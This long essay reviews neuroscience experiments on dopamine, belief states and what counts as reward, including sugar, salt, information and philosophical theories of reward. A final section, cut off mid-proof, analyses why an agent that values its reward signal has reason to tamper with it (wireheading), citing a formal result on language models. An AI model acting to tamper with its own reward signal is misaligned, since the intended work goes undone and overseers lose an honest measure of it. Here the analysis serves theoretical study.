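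After more than 20 days of training, the experimenters added occasional blocks of 2, 4, 6 or 8 microlitres. On average, each mouse had about 3,980 trials with each familiar size and 42 with each new size.

Suppose first that a mouse keeps one value for the odour. With small and large blocks equally common, the value settles near the average, 5.5 microlitres. A drop of size $r$ then produces an error of $r - 5.5$, and the value moves towards $r$ by a fraction $\alpha$ of that error. On the second trial of the block the error is

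$$\delta_2 = (1-\alpha)(r - 5.5)$$

which is smaller but still increases in a straight line with the size of the drop.

Now suppose that the mouse assumes every block is either small or large, and treats the first drop as a noisy reading of 1 or 10. If both are equally likely beforehand and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 microlitres (a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple), Bayes' rule gives

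$$b(\text{large}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r-5.5)}}$$

The prediction for the second trial is the average of 1 and 10, weighted by these beliefs. After a drop of 4 microlitres, the belief that the block is large is 0.18, so the mouse predicts 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 10 ≈ 2.6. A second drop of 4 exceeds this prediction by 1.4. After a drop of 8, the belief is 0.92 and the prediction is 9.3, so a second drop of 8 falls short by 1.3.

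| Drop (microlitres) | Trial 1 error, either mouse | Trial 2 error, one value ($\alpha = 0.2$) | Belief in a large block after trial 1 | Trial 2 error, with beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5 | −3.6 | 0.01 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −3.5 | −2.8 | 0.03 | +0.7 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −1.2 | 0.18 | +1.4 |
| 6 | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0.62 | −0.6 |
| 8 | +2.5 | +2.0 | 0.92 | −1.3 |
| 10 | +4.5 | +3.6 | 0.99 | +0.1 |

Four microlitres is more than a mouse expects when it believes it is in a small block, and eight is less than it expects when it believes it is in a large one. The errors in the last column therefore rise, fall and rise again. A mouse that learns only one value cannot produce this pattern, whatever its starting value or learning rate.

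The experimenters measured the activity of many dopamine neurons at once with a protein that glows when calcium enters a cell as it fires. On the first trial of a block, the response grew steadily with the size of the drop. On the second trial, the response was non-monotonic, and a cubic curve, which can bend twice, fitted it best. They compared six models, and only those that computed errors from beliefs reproduced the second-trial pattern. The best model had two states and did better than a version that added a state for the intermediate sizes.

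The mice's licking also supported the belief model. Between the first and second trials, it changed roughly in proportion to the size of the drop. Between the second and third, it increased after the smaller intermediate drops, decreased after the larger ones, and stayed about the same for sizes 1 and 10. The experimenters had fitted their models only to dopamine, so the licking was an independent check. The belief model's values matched the licking better than the one-value model's did, though by a modest margin (p = 0.032).

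The mice could probably tell 8 microlitres from 10, because their dopamine neurons' responses increased steadily with reward size on the first trial. This pattern changed only once a mouse had reason to expect a particular size.

The results were not entirely consistent. The bend was strongest on the second trial in some mice and spread over later trials in others. The response to the odour, which should also reflect the prediction, did not favour either model. After a small block, the mice licked more at the start of the next one, as if they expected a change, while the dopamine response to the odour still reflected the previous block. The prediction that drove the licking therefore differed somewhat from the one reflected in the dopamine response.

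### Learning about an option without trying it

In both experiments the drop came regardless of what the mouse did. Another test lets the mouse choose between poking its nose into a port on the left or one on the right. Only one port gives water at any time, and every so often they swap without warning. A simple learner changes the value of a port only when it tries that port. A mouse that understands the task can learn about both ports from either one, because a drop on the left means the right is empty.

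*Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* uses this difference to look for signs of inference in dopamine release. It reports that outcomes at the other port consistently influenced release in the nucleus accumbens, the main target of the dopamine neurons that best fit the prediction-error account.

Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, used a faster version of the task with five mice and compared a larger set of models. One port gave water on 75% of pokes and the other never did. The ports swapped roles after the mouse had earned between 7 and 23 drops. After some practice, mice took about 2.4 trials to switch to the new port.

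The competing models matter because reinforcement learning without beliefs can imitate inference if it is elaborate enough. One model lowers the value of the unchosen port whenever the chosen port gives a reward (a *counterfactual* update). Others let the values of ports not chosen recently decay, or raise the learning rate when outcomes become unpredictable. Qü and colleagues scored each model against a simple learner. For choices, they used the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters (lower is better). For dopamine, they measured how well each model's errors predicted recordings held back from the fitting (higher is better).

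| Model | Choices, relative to the simple learner (lower is better) | Dopamine, relative to the simple learner (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference alone | −537 | +119 |
| Beliefs with learned values | −531 | +81 |
| Counterfactual updates | −362 | −19 |
| Forgetting | −646 | +19 |
| Learning rate that adapts to surprise (Pearce–Hall) | −656 | +20 |
| Learning rate that adapts to expected and unexpected uncertainty | −678 | +23 |

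Several models scored slightly better than the Bayesian ones at predicting the mice's choices, but the differences were too small and too variable across the five mice to mean much. The two models that used beliefs fit the dopamine recordings clearly better than the others did.

When a mouse switched ports and got a drop, the dopamine response was larger if it had recently earned more drops at the port it had just left. Those earlier drops were evidence that the new port was empty, so the drop there was more surprising. The counterfactual model predicts this effect and the simple learner predicts little or none, but the simple learner fitted the dopamine recordings better overall.

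When mice stayed at a port and kept winning, their dopamine response to each new drop shrank but never disappeared. The Bayesian models predict this because the ports could have swapped at any moment, so even a mouse on a winning streak should keep some doubt. In the other models, a run of wins steadily reduces the prediction error towards zero.

With only five mice, the statistics rest on fairly strong assumptions about how individuals vary. The Bayesian model that performed best does not learn values from prediction errors. It only updates its belief about which port is good, so Qü and colleagues had to calculate an error afterwards by subtracting the predicted reward from the actual reward. They couldn't distinguish this model from the hybrid that uses prediction errors to learn the value of each state. Dopamine can therefore resemble a prediction error in a task where mice may not be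 learning from such errors.

### Reward as evidence about the hidden state

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues tested that possibility by turning dopamine neurons on and off. In their task, a mouse chooses left or right, and its choice lights up either an upper or a lower port. Each choice lights one particular port 80% of the time and the other port 20% of the time. The mouse then pokes the lit port and may get a reward. In some blocks the upper port gives a reward 80% of the time and the lower one 20%, in others these probabilities are reversed, and in neutral blocks both are 50%.

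The 18 mice mostly repeated a choice that had led to a drop through the usual transition, and tended to switch if the drop had followed an unusual transition. Switching made sense in that case because the other choice usually leads to the port that gave the drop. A model in which the mouse learns the value of each port separately and plans ahead could explain these choices as well as one in which it infers which port is currently good.

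Dopamine responses again distinguished value based on inferred states from value based on raw observations. If a mouse had been rewarded at the upper port on the last trial and the lower port lit up on this one, the dopamine response to the light was smaller. Nothing had happened at the lower port to change its value directly, so the mice must have used what they knew about how the two ports were related. In the nucleus accumbens, this effect reversed when the outcome arrived, as expected for a prediction error.

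In a new group of mice, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then used light-sensitive proteins to activate dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome. If drops change the next choice through the dopamine they release, extra dopamine should act like an extra drop. But the stimulation had no detectable effect on the next choice, and the data were about 20 times more probable if it did nothing than if it worked like a reward. Inhibiting the neurons in another group also had no detectable effect, with a corresponding ratio of about 16 to 1.

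The stimulation was strong enough to affect behavior, since the same mice would poke a port repeatedly to get it. When it came right after the left-or-right choice instead of at the outcome, it made them more likely to repeat that choice. Stimulation at the outcome also led the mice to start the next trial sooner. In a simpler task, the inhibition was effective too, making mice less likely to repeat the action they had just taken.

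Blanco-Pozo and colleagues suggest that the drop influenced the mouse's choices as evidence of which port was good, rather than through dopamine. They built a two-part network to show how this could work. One part, representing the prefrontal cortex, is a recurrent network that learns to predict the next observation. The other, representing the basal ganglia (a group of structures that includes the accumbens), learns values and actions from prediction errors. After training, they froze every connection to prevent further learning. The network still changed its choices from trial to trial, because each outcome altered the activity in the first part, and the second part had already learned how to respond to that activity.

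The network also explains why the timing of stimulation mattered. A positive error strengthens the action just taken in the state where it was taken. An error after the first choice therefore strengthens going left, while an error at the outcome strengthens poking the upper port when it is lit, which does not affect the next choice between left and right.

The network shows that the idea works, but it needed some adjustment. The first version reacted to both drops and missing drops, while real mice reacted much more to drops. To reproduce this difference, the team made the recurrent part treat a drop at each port as a distinct event and a missing drop as no input. Because the mice were highly trained, the result doesn't rule out that dopamine originally taught them the task, as it does in the network.

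Like the robot that can't see its work, these mice seem to use a reward in two ways. The reward produces a prediction error that can slowly change a state's estimated value, and it immediately changes which state the mouse thinks it is in.

### Predictions that behave like beliefs

Every model that did well in these comparisons applies Bayes' rule to a list of states that the experimenters supplied, but the brain may not work this way. Hennig and colleagues trained networks only to predict reward, without giving them a list of states, and the networks still reproduced the dopamine patterns for both the uncertain drop and the two familiar sizes.

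Those networks had 50 units, but two were enough to get the errors right in the 90% task. The full description of that task has 25 states, one for each short step of the wait for an odour or a drop, and a correct belief gives each state a probability. Two units can't carry all those probabilities. Hennig and colleagues found that the two-unit network's activity contained much less information about the beliefs but retained enough to predict reward.

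A network with random internal connections could predict reward nearly as well as the trained networks if its activity faded slowly enough and training adjusted only how the prediction was read from it. But the trained networks differed in how long they remembered events. After an odour, the mouse may wait up to 14 time steps for a drop of reward. After a drop, the next odour can't come for 10 steps, and is then equally likely at any moment. All the trained networks stayed active longer after an odour than after a drop, as a correct belief would, while the networks with random connections did not.

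The dopamine recordings therefore can't show whether some part of the brain represents a probability for each state. The prefrontal experiment is consistent with the brain having a separate area for inference, but silencing part of a network that had only learned to predict reward might have much the same effect.

The difference affects what an agent could come to value. Training on reward alone does not push a network to distinguish two states that always lead to the same reward. If a real mug and a taped-up photograph of one always led to the same reward for the robot, the network could treat them as one state.

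### Dopamine errors for cues without value

Animals also learn about things that have no bearing on reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) presented 14 rats with two pairs of neutral cues, A then B and C then D, without food. At first, each cue produced a burst of dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. The bursts shrank as the cues became familiar, but they shrank faster for B and D, which the rats could predict from the preceding cue.

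Costa and colleagues trained five more rats and then reversed the order of the cues in each pair, to test whether the rats had just been getting used to the second cue. The responses to B and D returned at once when these cues came first, unannounced, although the rats had heard them just as often as before. With another six rats, they swapped the partners, so that D followed A and B followed C. The responses to B and D increased again, but more slowly. The rats had evidently learned to expect a particular cue, not merely that something would follow.

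The main group then learned that B brought food. After that, the rats went to the food port more during A than during C, although neither cue had ever come with food. They had apparently combined "A leads to B" with "B leads to food". Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) had already found, in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, that dopamine neurons respond to this kind of inferred value. Costa and colleagues expected dopamine release to show the same effect, but in rats with intact brains, A and C produced about the same amount. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes that rats need for this inference, reduced the response to A but not to the other cues. The team suggests that dopamine release can differ from the neurons' firing because local circuits also influence release. This experiment gives weaker support for a dopamine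 response to inferred value than the earlier recordings.

The errors for neutral cues are harder to dismiss. A defender of the standard account could say that a rat values a new sound because it might carry useful information, or because sounds have preceded food before. Costa and colleagues reply that rats will not work to hear cues they have learned about in this way. They add that if A and C had been rewarding themselves, the responses to them should have grown with training, as the response to B did once food followed it. They largely accept another possibility, that dopamine marks whatever is salient, but point out that if a cue is salient partly because it is unexpected, the brain still has to compute a prediction error to determine its salience.

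Dudhabhate and Costa describe an alternative to the standard account. Dopamine may also signal errors about the features an animal uses to recognize states, in which case it would help build the world model as well as the values attached to it.

This makes the earlier recordings a little harder to interpret. A drop of 4 or 8 microlitres is unusual for a mouse used to 1 and 10, and part of the response to it could be surprise at the size itself. Surprise alone wouldn't explain why the mice then licked more after the smaller intermediate drops and less after the larger ones, and it wouldn't obviously explain why a late drop means something different in the 100% task than in the 90% task. The best available explanation for those results is still that the animal's value estimate takes inferred states, or something that behaves like them, as its input. The experiments varied what the animals could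 infer about the coming reward, which was always water, sugar water or food pellets, but did not test what makes a drop of sugar water count as a reward to a mouse.

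## What serves as reward in the brain

A drop of sugar water tastes sweet, wets the mouth and later supplies the body with fuel. The mice that learned to expect small or large drops got all of these together, so recordings of their dopamine can't show whether the $r$ in the prediction error stands for the taste, the fuel, or the animal's own estimate of how much the drop will benefit it. To separate these possibilities, researchers give an animal one of these without the others, or change what its body needs while the drop stays the same.

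### Sugar without sweetness

Taste cells need the protein TRPM5 to signal sweetness, so mice engineered to lack it can't taste sugar. In 2008, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues offered such mice plain water and water with sucrose (table sugar). According to Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste*, the mice came to prefer the sugar water within about ten minutes. When the experimenters replaced the sucrose with sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, normal mice preferred it but the sweet-blind mice never did. Sucrose also raised dopamine levels in the sweet-blind mice's brains.

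*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes a test of how the brain learns about sugar's nutrient value. Mice that cannot taste sweetness received sucrose on one side and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Afterwards, two control groups preferred the side where the sucrose had been, with preference scores of 70% and 79%. A third group, which lacked certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger, scored 50%, meaning no preference. The statistical support is modest, because the third group differed from only one of the two control groups at the usual 5% threshold. But the mice that learned the preference best were also those in which sucrose had activated the dopamine neurons most.

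Sugar can be rewarding without any sweet taste, and its calories don't fully explain the reward. The review *Dietary sugars* cites an experiment in which mice that can't taste sweetness chose between two bottles for 24 hours. They learned to prefer glucose but not fructose, although the two sugars supply about the same energy. The mice's bodies apparently respond to some effect of glucose that fructose lacks.

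Taste still matters when it is available. In *Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain*, female mice could eat both fatty chow and chocolate. Normal mice ate 9 kilocalories of chocolate a day, while mice that could not taste sweetness ate 3. Both groups ate about the same amount of chow. Food therefore seems to reward mice in at least two ways, quickly through taste and more slowly through its effects inside the body.

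### A cue for salt

A change in what the body needs can turn a disgusting taste into a pleasant one. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, tested whether such a change also alters an animal's response to a cue for that taste. They fitted each of 12 rats with a tube into the mouth. Whenever one lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rat got a squirt of salt solution three times as concentrated as seawater. Sugar water followed the appearance of a second lever, and nothing followed a third. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and to back away from the salt lever, with some pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

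After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe shortage of sodium, which the rats had never experienced. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change.

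The rats tasted the salt again only after this, and they now responded to it with the tongue and paw movements that rats make to sugar. Tasting it didn't make the lever more attractive. Five days later, with their sodium restored, the rats lost much of their interest in the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

A learner that keeps a single value for the lever can't do this, because all its experience with the lever was bad. Adding the body's condition to the state wouldn't help, since the rats had no experience of the lever in the new condition. The rats must have remembered that the lever meant a salty taste, and their brains must have somehow worked out what that taste was worth to a body short of salt.

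Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from an earlier model. In simplified form it is

$$\tilde V(s_t) = r_t + \log \kappa + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is the learned worth of the cue and $\kappa$ stands for the current state of the brain and body. In the condition in which the rat was trained, $\kappa$ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the cue keeps its learned value. If that value is −2 and sodium shortage raises $\kappa$ to 55, the logarithm is about 4 and the cue's value becomes +2. Because $\log \kappa$ is added, it can reverse the sign, whereas multiplying −2 by a positive number never could. The formula describes the reversal more than it explains it, because nothing in it determines how large $\kappa$ should be, or why the salt lever's value should change and the sugar lever's should not.

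Rats don't always work out new values this way. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes an experiment by Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Some then ate their fill. These full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones when pressing no longer produced food, but stopped after a few trials when it did. They apparently had to eat the food while full to learn that it was now worth little. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge similar failures in earlier salt experiments, where rats didn't pursue actions that had once earned salt until they had tasted it again. They suggest that success depends on a distinctive cue, so an animal may be able to recalculate the worth of a cue but not of an action.

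They also didn't record dopamine. In 21 other rats, they counted cells containing Fos, a protein that neurons make after a period of activity. The salt lever and the sodium shortage together raised the count more than fourfold in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. Fos shows that cells have been active, but not what signal they sent.

Other experiments measured dopamine more directly. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, found that a sodium shortage changes how rats' dopamine neurons respond to the taste of salt. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues, in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats eat their fill of either food pellets or sugar solution and then choose between the two. Dopamine release fell for the one they had just had, and it rose for the sugar solution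 after they had filled up on food. So the value of $r$ for the same mouthful depends on the condition of the body.

### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer an explanation of how need determines reward. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature, blood sugar and sodium near a set point. Keramati and Gutkin define *drive* as the distance between the body's current state $H$ and its set point $H^*$:

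$$D(H) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $h_i$ is the level of one such quantity, and $n$ and $m$ control how steeply drive grows with the deficit. If an outcome changes the body's state by an amount $K$, its reward is the reduction in drive:

$$r(H,K) = D(H) - D(H+K)$$

For example, let $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, so that drive for a single quantity is the square of the deficit. A mouthful of food or salt adds 2 units.

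| Deficit before | Deficit after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 unit over | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 units over | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same mouthful is a large reward for a body in great need and a punishment for one that already has enough. A rat that remembers the lever as a sign of salt, and computes the reward from its present state, would therefore normally avoid the lever but approach it when short of sodium. This formula explains the change of sign, which the formula with $\kappa$ does not. Other needs also affect the reward. If the body with a deficit of 10 in food is equally short of water, the reward for the mouthful falls from 36 to about 23, which matches the observation that animals in great need of one thing care less about others.

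An agent that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close to balance as it can. Keramati and Gutkin prove this in continuous time, but the reason is easier to see in discrete steps. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The agent can't change its starting drive $D_0$, so to increase the left side it has to reduce the discounted sum of its future drives. This works only if $\gamma$ is below 1. Without discounting, gains and losses cancel, and an agent that alternates between starving and gorging gets the same total as one that stays steady and ends at the same point.

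Because future deviations count, such an agent can also learn to act before one occurs. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a cue before daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature fell less each day, and after eight days it no longer fell. When the cue appeared on the ninth day without an injection, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin argue that a model in which current need adjusts a learned value can't explain this, because the body is still in balance when the cue appears, so there is no current need that could adjust the value.

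A body takes time to absorb food, but dopamine neurons respond to an unexpected mouthful at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain estimates $K$ from taste and other sensations in the mouth, and computes the reward from that estimate, $\hat K$:

$$r(H,\hat K) = D(H) - D(H+\hat K)$$

They support this with an older experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead. In one group the water went into the mouth, and pecking at the yellow key increased, then faded as the animals became less thirsty. In the other group a tube took the same amount straight to the stomach, and the animals never took up pecking the yellow key, although it would have relieved their thirst. When the experimenters split the water between the two routes, the animals stopped after the same total amount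 regardless of the split. The reward seems to depend on an estimate based on sensations in the mouth, while the need ends when enough water has actually arrived.

The estimate can be wrong. Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories, as an overestimate of what it does for the body. They note that maximizing reward keeps the body in balance only as long as $\hat K$ is an unbiased estimate of $K$. (Even that isn't quite enough when drive is curved. For the body with a deficit of 10, an estimate that is 0 half the time and 4 the other half averages the correct 2, but the resulting rewards of 0 and 64 average 32 instead of 36.)

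Salt provides a clearer case of error. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, point out that rats short of sodium like lithium chloride as much as table salt, probably because the nerve fibres that respond to sodium also respond to lithium. Lithium does nothing for the shortage, and experimenters use lithium chloride to make rats feel sick. Duriez and colleagues built a simulated rat that starts with an inborn estimate of what a salty taste is worth and corrects it from experience:

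$$\hat K \leftarrow \hat K + \epsilon\,(K - \hat K)$$

Duriez and colleagues' simulated rats drank sodium and lithium equally and reproduced the rise and fall of dopamine with need. The equal preference doesn't test the theory, because they gave the two salts the same starting estimate. The model adds a way for an animal to learn that a taste has misled it.

The correction may also help explain the sweet-blind mice, which are otherwise a problem for the theory. These mice can't taste sweetness, so their estimate of sugar's benefit should be close to zero, and sugar shouldn't reward them. If the estimate can attach to a place or a spout and the body can correct it afterwards, they could learn where the useful liquid is. But de Araujo's team also found that sugar raised the mice's dopamine, so the signal from the gut may be a reward in its own right. The results from thirsty animals with stomach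 tubes suggest that water doesn't work the same way.

Keramati and Gutkin themselves doubt that need accounts for all reward. To model overeating, they add a term $T$ for very tasty food, which applies whether or not the body needs the food. With $T = 5$, the mouthful in the last row of the table would be worth 1 instead of −4, so the simulated animal would keep eating past its set point.

### News that cannot change the outcome

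Animals also seek things that have no taste and meet no bodily need, such as information. In 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka reported an experiment in which monkeys chose between two targets on a screen by looking at one of them. Either choice led to a large or a small drink of water, with equal probability, a few seconds later. One target was followed by a symbol that showed which drink was coming, and the other by a random symbol. The monkeys came to prefer the informative target, although the information could not change the drink. Dopamine neurons that responded to the prospect of more water also responded more strongly to the informative target than to the other one.

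A belief state that only predicts water doesn't explain this. If a large drink is worth 1 and a small one 0, the monkey's value estimate is 0.5 before the symbol appears. The symbol can raise or lower that estimate, but the average stays at 0.5. The two targets therefore have the same expected reward, unless knowing the size in advance helps the monkey drink.

The preference makes sense if some of the reward depends on the belief itself. If the monkey were rewarded for certainty, as in the measure from Araya-López and colleagues, the informative target would bring more reward. News would also increase the average reward if a monkey enjoys looking forward to a large drink more than it minds knowing that a small one is coming. For example, suppose the pleasure of anticipation is the square of the probability of a large drink, and that probability starts at 0.5. The pleasure is then 0.25 before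 the news and either 1 or 0 afterwards, which averages 0.5. Any reward that curves upwards with the probability favours learning the outcome early, so we can't tell from the monkeys' choices alone which one they had.

Rigoli considers curiosity an innate motive, since very young children seek novelty and surprise even when they get nothing else from it. A taste for information could have evolved much as a taste for sugar did, because information is usually useful. In that case, the monkeys' choice resembles the appetite for saccharin. Still, the trigger for this reward is a change in what the animal knows, which is quite different from a drop of liquid on the tongue.

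### Innate signals

None of these experiments settles what reward corresponds to in people, who work for things like degrees, grandchildren and strangers' approval. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that philosophers and neuroscientists want reward to fill two roles. It should be a simple signal that an inborn mechanism could produce and that could train the value estimate. It should also be what a person is ultimately trying to get.

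The view he calls nativism, which he finds implicit in much neuroscience, holds that reward consists of innate signals set off by *primary reinforcers* such as rich food, sex and injury. Everything else, including money, becomes valuable by predicting them. This view fits temporal-difference learning well because it gives the learner a fixed set of events to learn from.

De Font-Reaulx objects that if the reward signal itself is the goal, science and love become means of stimulating the same few mechanisms, as in hedonism. The best possible life would then consist of pressing a button that produces the signal. But people see that kind of behaviour, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem, and they can sometimes stop when they reflect on it.

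A nativist could lengthen the list of reinforcers. Rigoli cites evidence that very young children, in every culture studied, help others and seek closeness without being taught to. If company and discovery are innate rewards, a scientist need not be working for calories. This doesn't answer the objection, because the button could produce the signals for company and discovery as well. A better reply is that the objection confuses the source of a reward with the standard by which a person judges plans. Innate signals might train a person's preferences without being what the person prefers. A nativist who says this gives up the claim that innate signals are the standard for judging plans, and then has to explain what is.

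### Acquired goals

Another view starts from the second job and identifies reward with reaching one's goals, including acquired ones. De Font-Reaulx's examples are proving a mathematical conjecture, seeing one's children flourish and doing what is morally right. He associates the view with Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, who proposed in 2019 that animals compare their current internal state with a desired one and try to reduce the distance across several dimensions. Their proposal is close to Keramati and Gutkin's formula, but replaces some of the bodily set points with goals.

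Some evidence suggests that animals can acquire new ends. Rigoli describes a study by John Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, so that the rats associated it with sickness. Afterwards the rats still pressed a lever just to make the cue appear. Rigoli concludes that they had come to want the cue for its own sake, since they no longer valued the sugar water it predicted.

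The rats could instead have been pressing for an outdated value estimate. A temporal-difference learner stores a value for the cue, and making the food disgusting somewhere else doesn't change that value. One test would be to keep presenting the cue without food. An outdated estimate should fade as prediction errors correct it, while a genuine reward should keep motivating the rats, apart from any effect of boredom.

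De Font-Reaulx's main objection concerns where goals come from. If people learn them, that learning needs something to aim at, which on this view is what goals were supposed to provide. He adds that the wish to prove a conjecture and the pull of a high-calorie snack work so differently that it is odd to give both the same place in the theory. Rigoli partly answers the first point by proposing that learning begins with innate incentives, that cues accompanying them become incentives too, and that people also adopt the aims of those they imitate. This stops the regress, but it makes the theory depend on innate signals again.

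In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv question an assumption behind much of this debate: that the brain assigns each outcome a number and compares the numbers. A very thirsty person offered an orange or a car takes the orange, and someone who has to get across town takes the car, but neither has to rate both options on a common scale. People also sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which couldn't happen if each option had one fixed value. Hayden and Niv suggest that brains often learn directly what to do. They accept that people can compute values when they have to, so if they are right, something like $r$ may guide fewer choices than is often assumed, but it could still exist.

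### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx agrees with nativists that reward signals are innate and simple, but he proposes that they are evidence about a hidden quantity he calls *basic value*, which the mind tries to track and increase. People aren't trying to obtain the signals themselves. He compares this with vision, where light on the retina updates a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina.

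If wanting rests on an estimate, evidence other than a reward signal can change it. This would explain why reasoning can change what people want. In his example, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less, even though no reward signal has arrived.

To make the idea precise, he changes the standard decision problem. A hidden parameter $\theta$ fixes the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. The agent never observes $\theta$ or $u_\theta$. After each step it receives an observation $o$, the reward signal, whose probability depends on $\theta$ and on what happened. It then updates its beliefs about $\theta$ by Bayes' rule,

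$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1},\theta)\; b_t(\theta)$$

and averages over the possibilities to estimate value:

$$\hat V(s) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, V^*_\theta(s)$$

Here $V^*_\theta$ is the highest long-run total of basic value if $\theta$ is true. The formulas have the same form as in the dog and leash example, but the agent is now uncertain about what is worth having as well as about the state of the world. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal and basic value are identical.

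The brain may not carry out Bayesian calculations, so de Font-Reaulx also considers an agent that feeds the signal into the usual temporal-difference rule. If $\theta^*$ is the true parameter, the estimates still converge on the right values as long as the signal is correct on average for each step:

$$E[o_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}] = u_{\theta^*}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The result assumes an agent that keeps a separate value for each state. For such an agent, noise in the signal does no lasting harm, but bias does. De Font-Reaulx's example of failure is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal is sugar.

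| Food | Basic value | Noisy but unbiased signal | Sugar signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1.0 | 0 or 2, equally often | 0.4 |
| Cake | 0.2 | −0.8 or 1.2, equally often | 1.0 |

With the noisy signal, the agent's estimates settle at 1.0 for the apple and 0.2 for the cake, so it learns to eat apples. With the sugar signal, they settle at 0.4 for the apple and 1.0 for the cake, so it learns to eat cake. More experience makes the agent's choice more consistent but doesn't change it.

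Keramati and Gutkin's theory has nearly the same structure. An animal uses taste to estimate what food does for its body, and following that estimate serves the body only if the estimate is unbiased. A rat short of sodium that drinks lithium is getting misleading evidence of this kind. The target, sodium balance, is a physical quantity that an experimenter can measure, so it is clear when the taste signal is wrong. It is less clear that the rat's mind represents sodium balance as a goal, because a rule that makes salty tastes rewarding whenever sodium is low would produce the same behaviour.

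For people, it is hard to say what the reward signals are evidence of. Someone unsure how far away a tree is can walk over and touch it, but someone unsure whether cake is worth eating can consult only more reward signals and their own reflection. One hypothesis might be that health matters and sweetness makes food seem healthier than it is, and another that sweetness itself matters. If both predict the same signal from every slice of cake, eating more cake can't show which is right. The agent's choice between them then depends on its initial assumptions, and evidentialism doesn't explain where those come from.

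De Font-Reaulx replies to a related worry, that his view needs objective values in the world. He defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. His example is Kurt, who tries to maximize holiness. One can explain what Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy. That works as a psychological explanation, but if nothing is holy, Kurt's estimates have no true value to converge on, so the convergence result has little to apply to.

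The two versions of the model also respond differently to an artificial reward signal. Suppose a pill produces a reward signal of 1 in every situation. A Bayesian agent that knows this assigns the signal the same probability under every $\theta$, so taking the pill doesn't change its beliefs, just as the picture from a covered camera didn't change the robot's. An agent that uses the temporal-difference rule raises its estimate for taking the pill until it reaches 1. De Font-Reaulx's claim that a rational evidentialist agent would not wirehead, because it would be feeding itself misleading evidence, therefore holds for an agent that models where its signals come from. The dopamine recordings are mostly evidence for the temporal-difference rule, but none of this settles whether animals and people resist such signals in practice.

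## Why an agent that values a signal has reason to tamper with it

An agent that scores plans by the reward signal it expects would take de Font-Reaulx's pill, unless something else paid better. AI safety researchers make the same argument about machines, and it does not depend on how brains produce reward. It has three premises:

1. The agent chooses the plan from which it expects the most reward signal.
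2. Some plan would raise the signal more than the intended task would, without bringing about the intended outcome.
3. The agent can find that plan and carry it out.

An agent that meets all three conditions has a reason to tamper with the signal. The robot with the covered camera was an example, and it was working properly and understood its task.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a simple version. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Tampering always yields 1, honest work yields at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average, and the agent can tamper in every state. Tampering for ever is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, and no plan can be worth more. An agent that works honestly for one step and afterwards does whatever is best gets at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is

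$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}}$$

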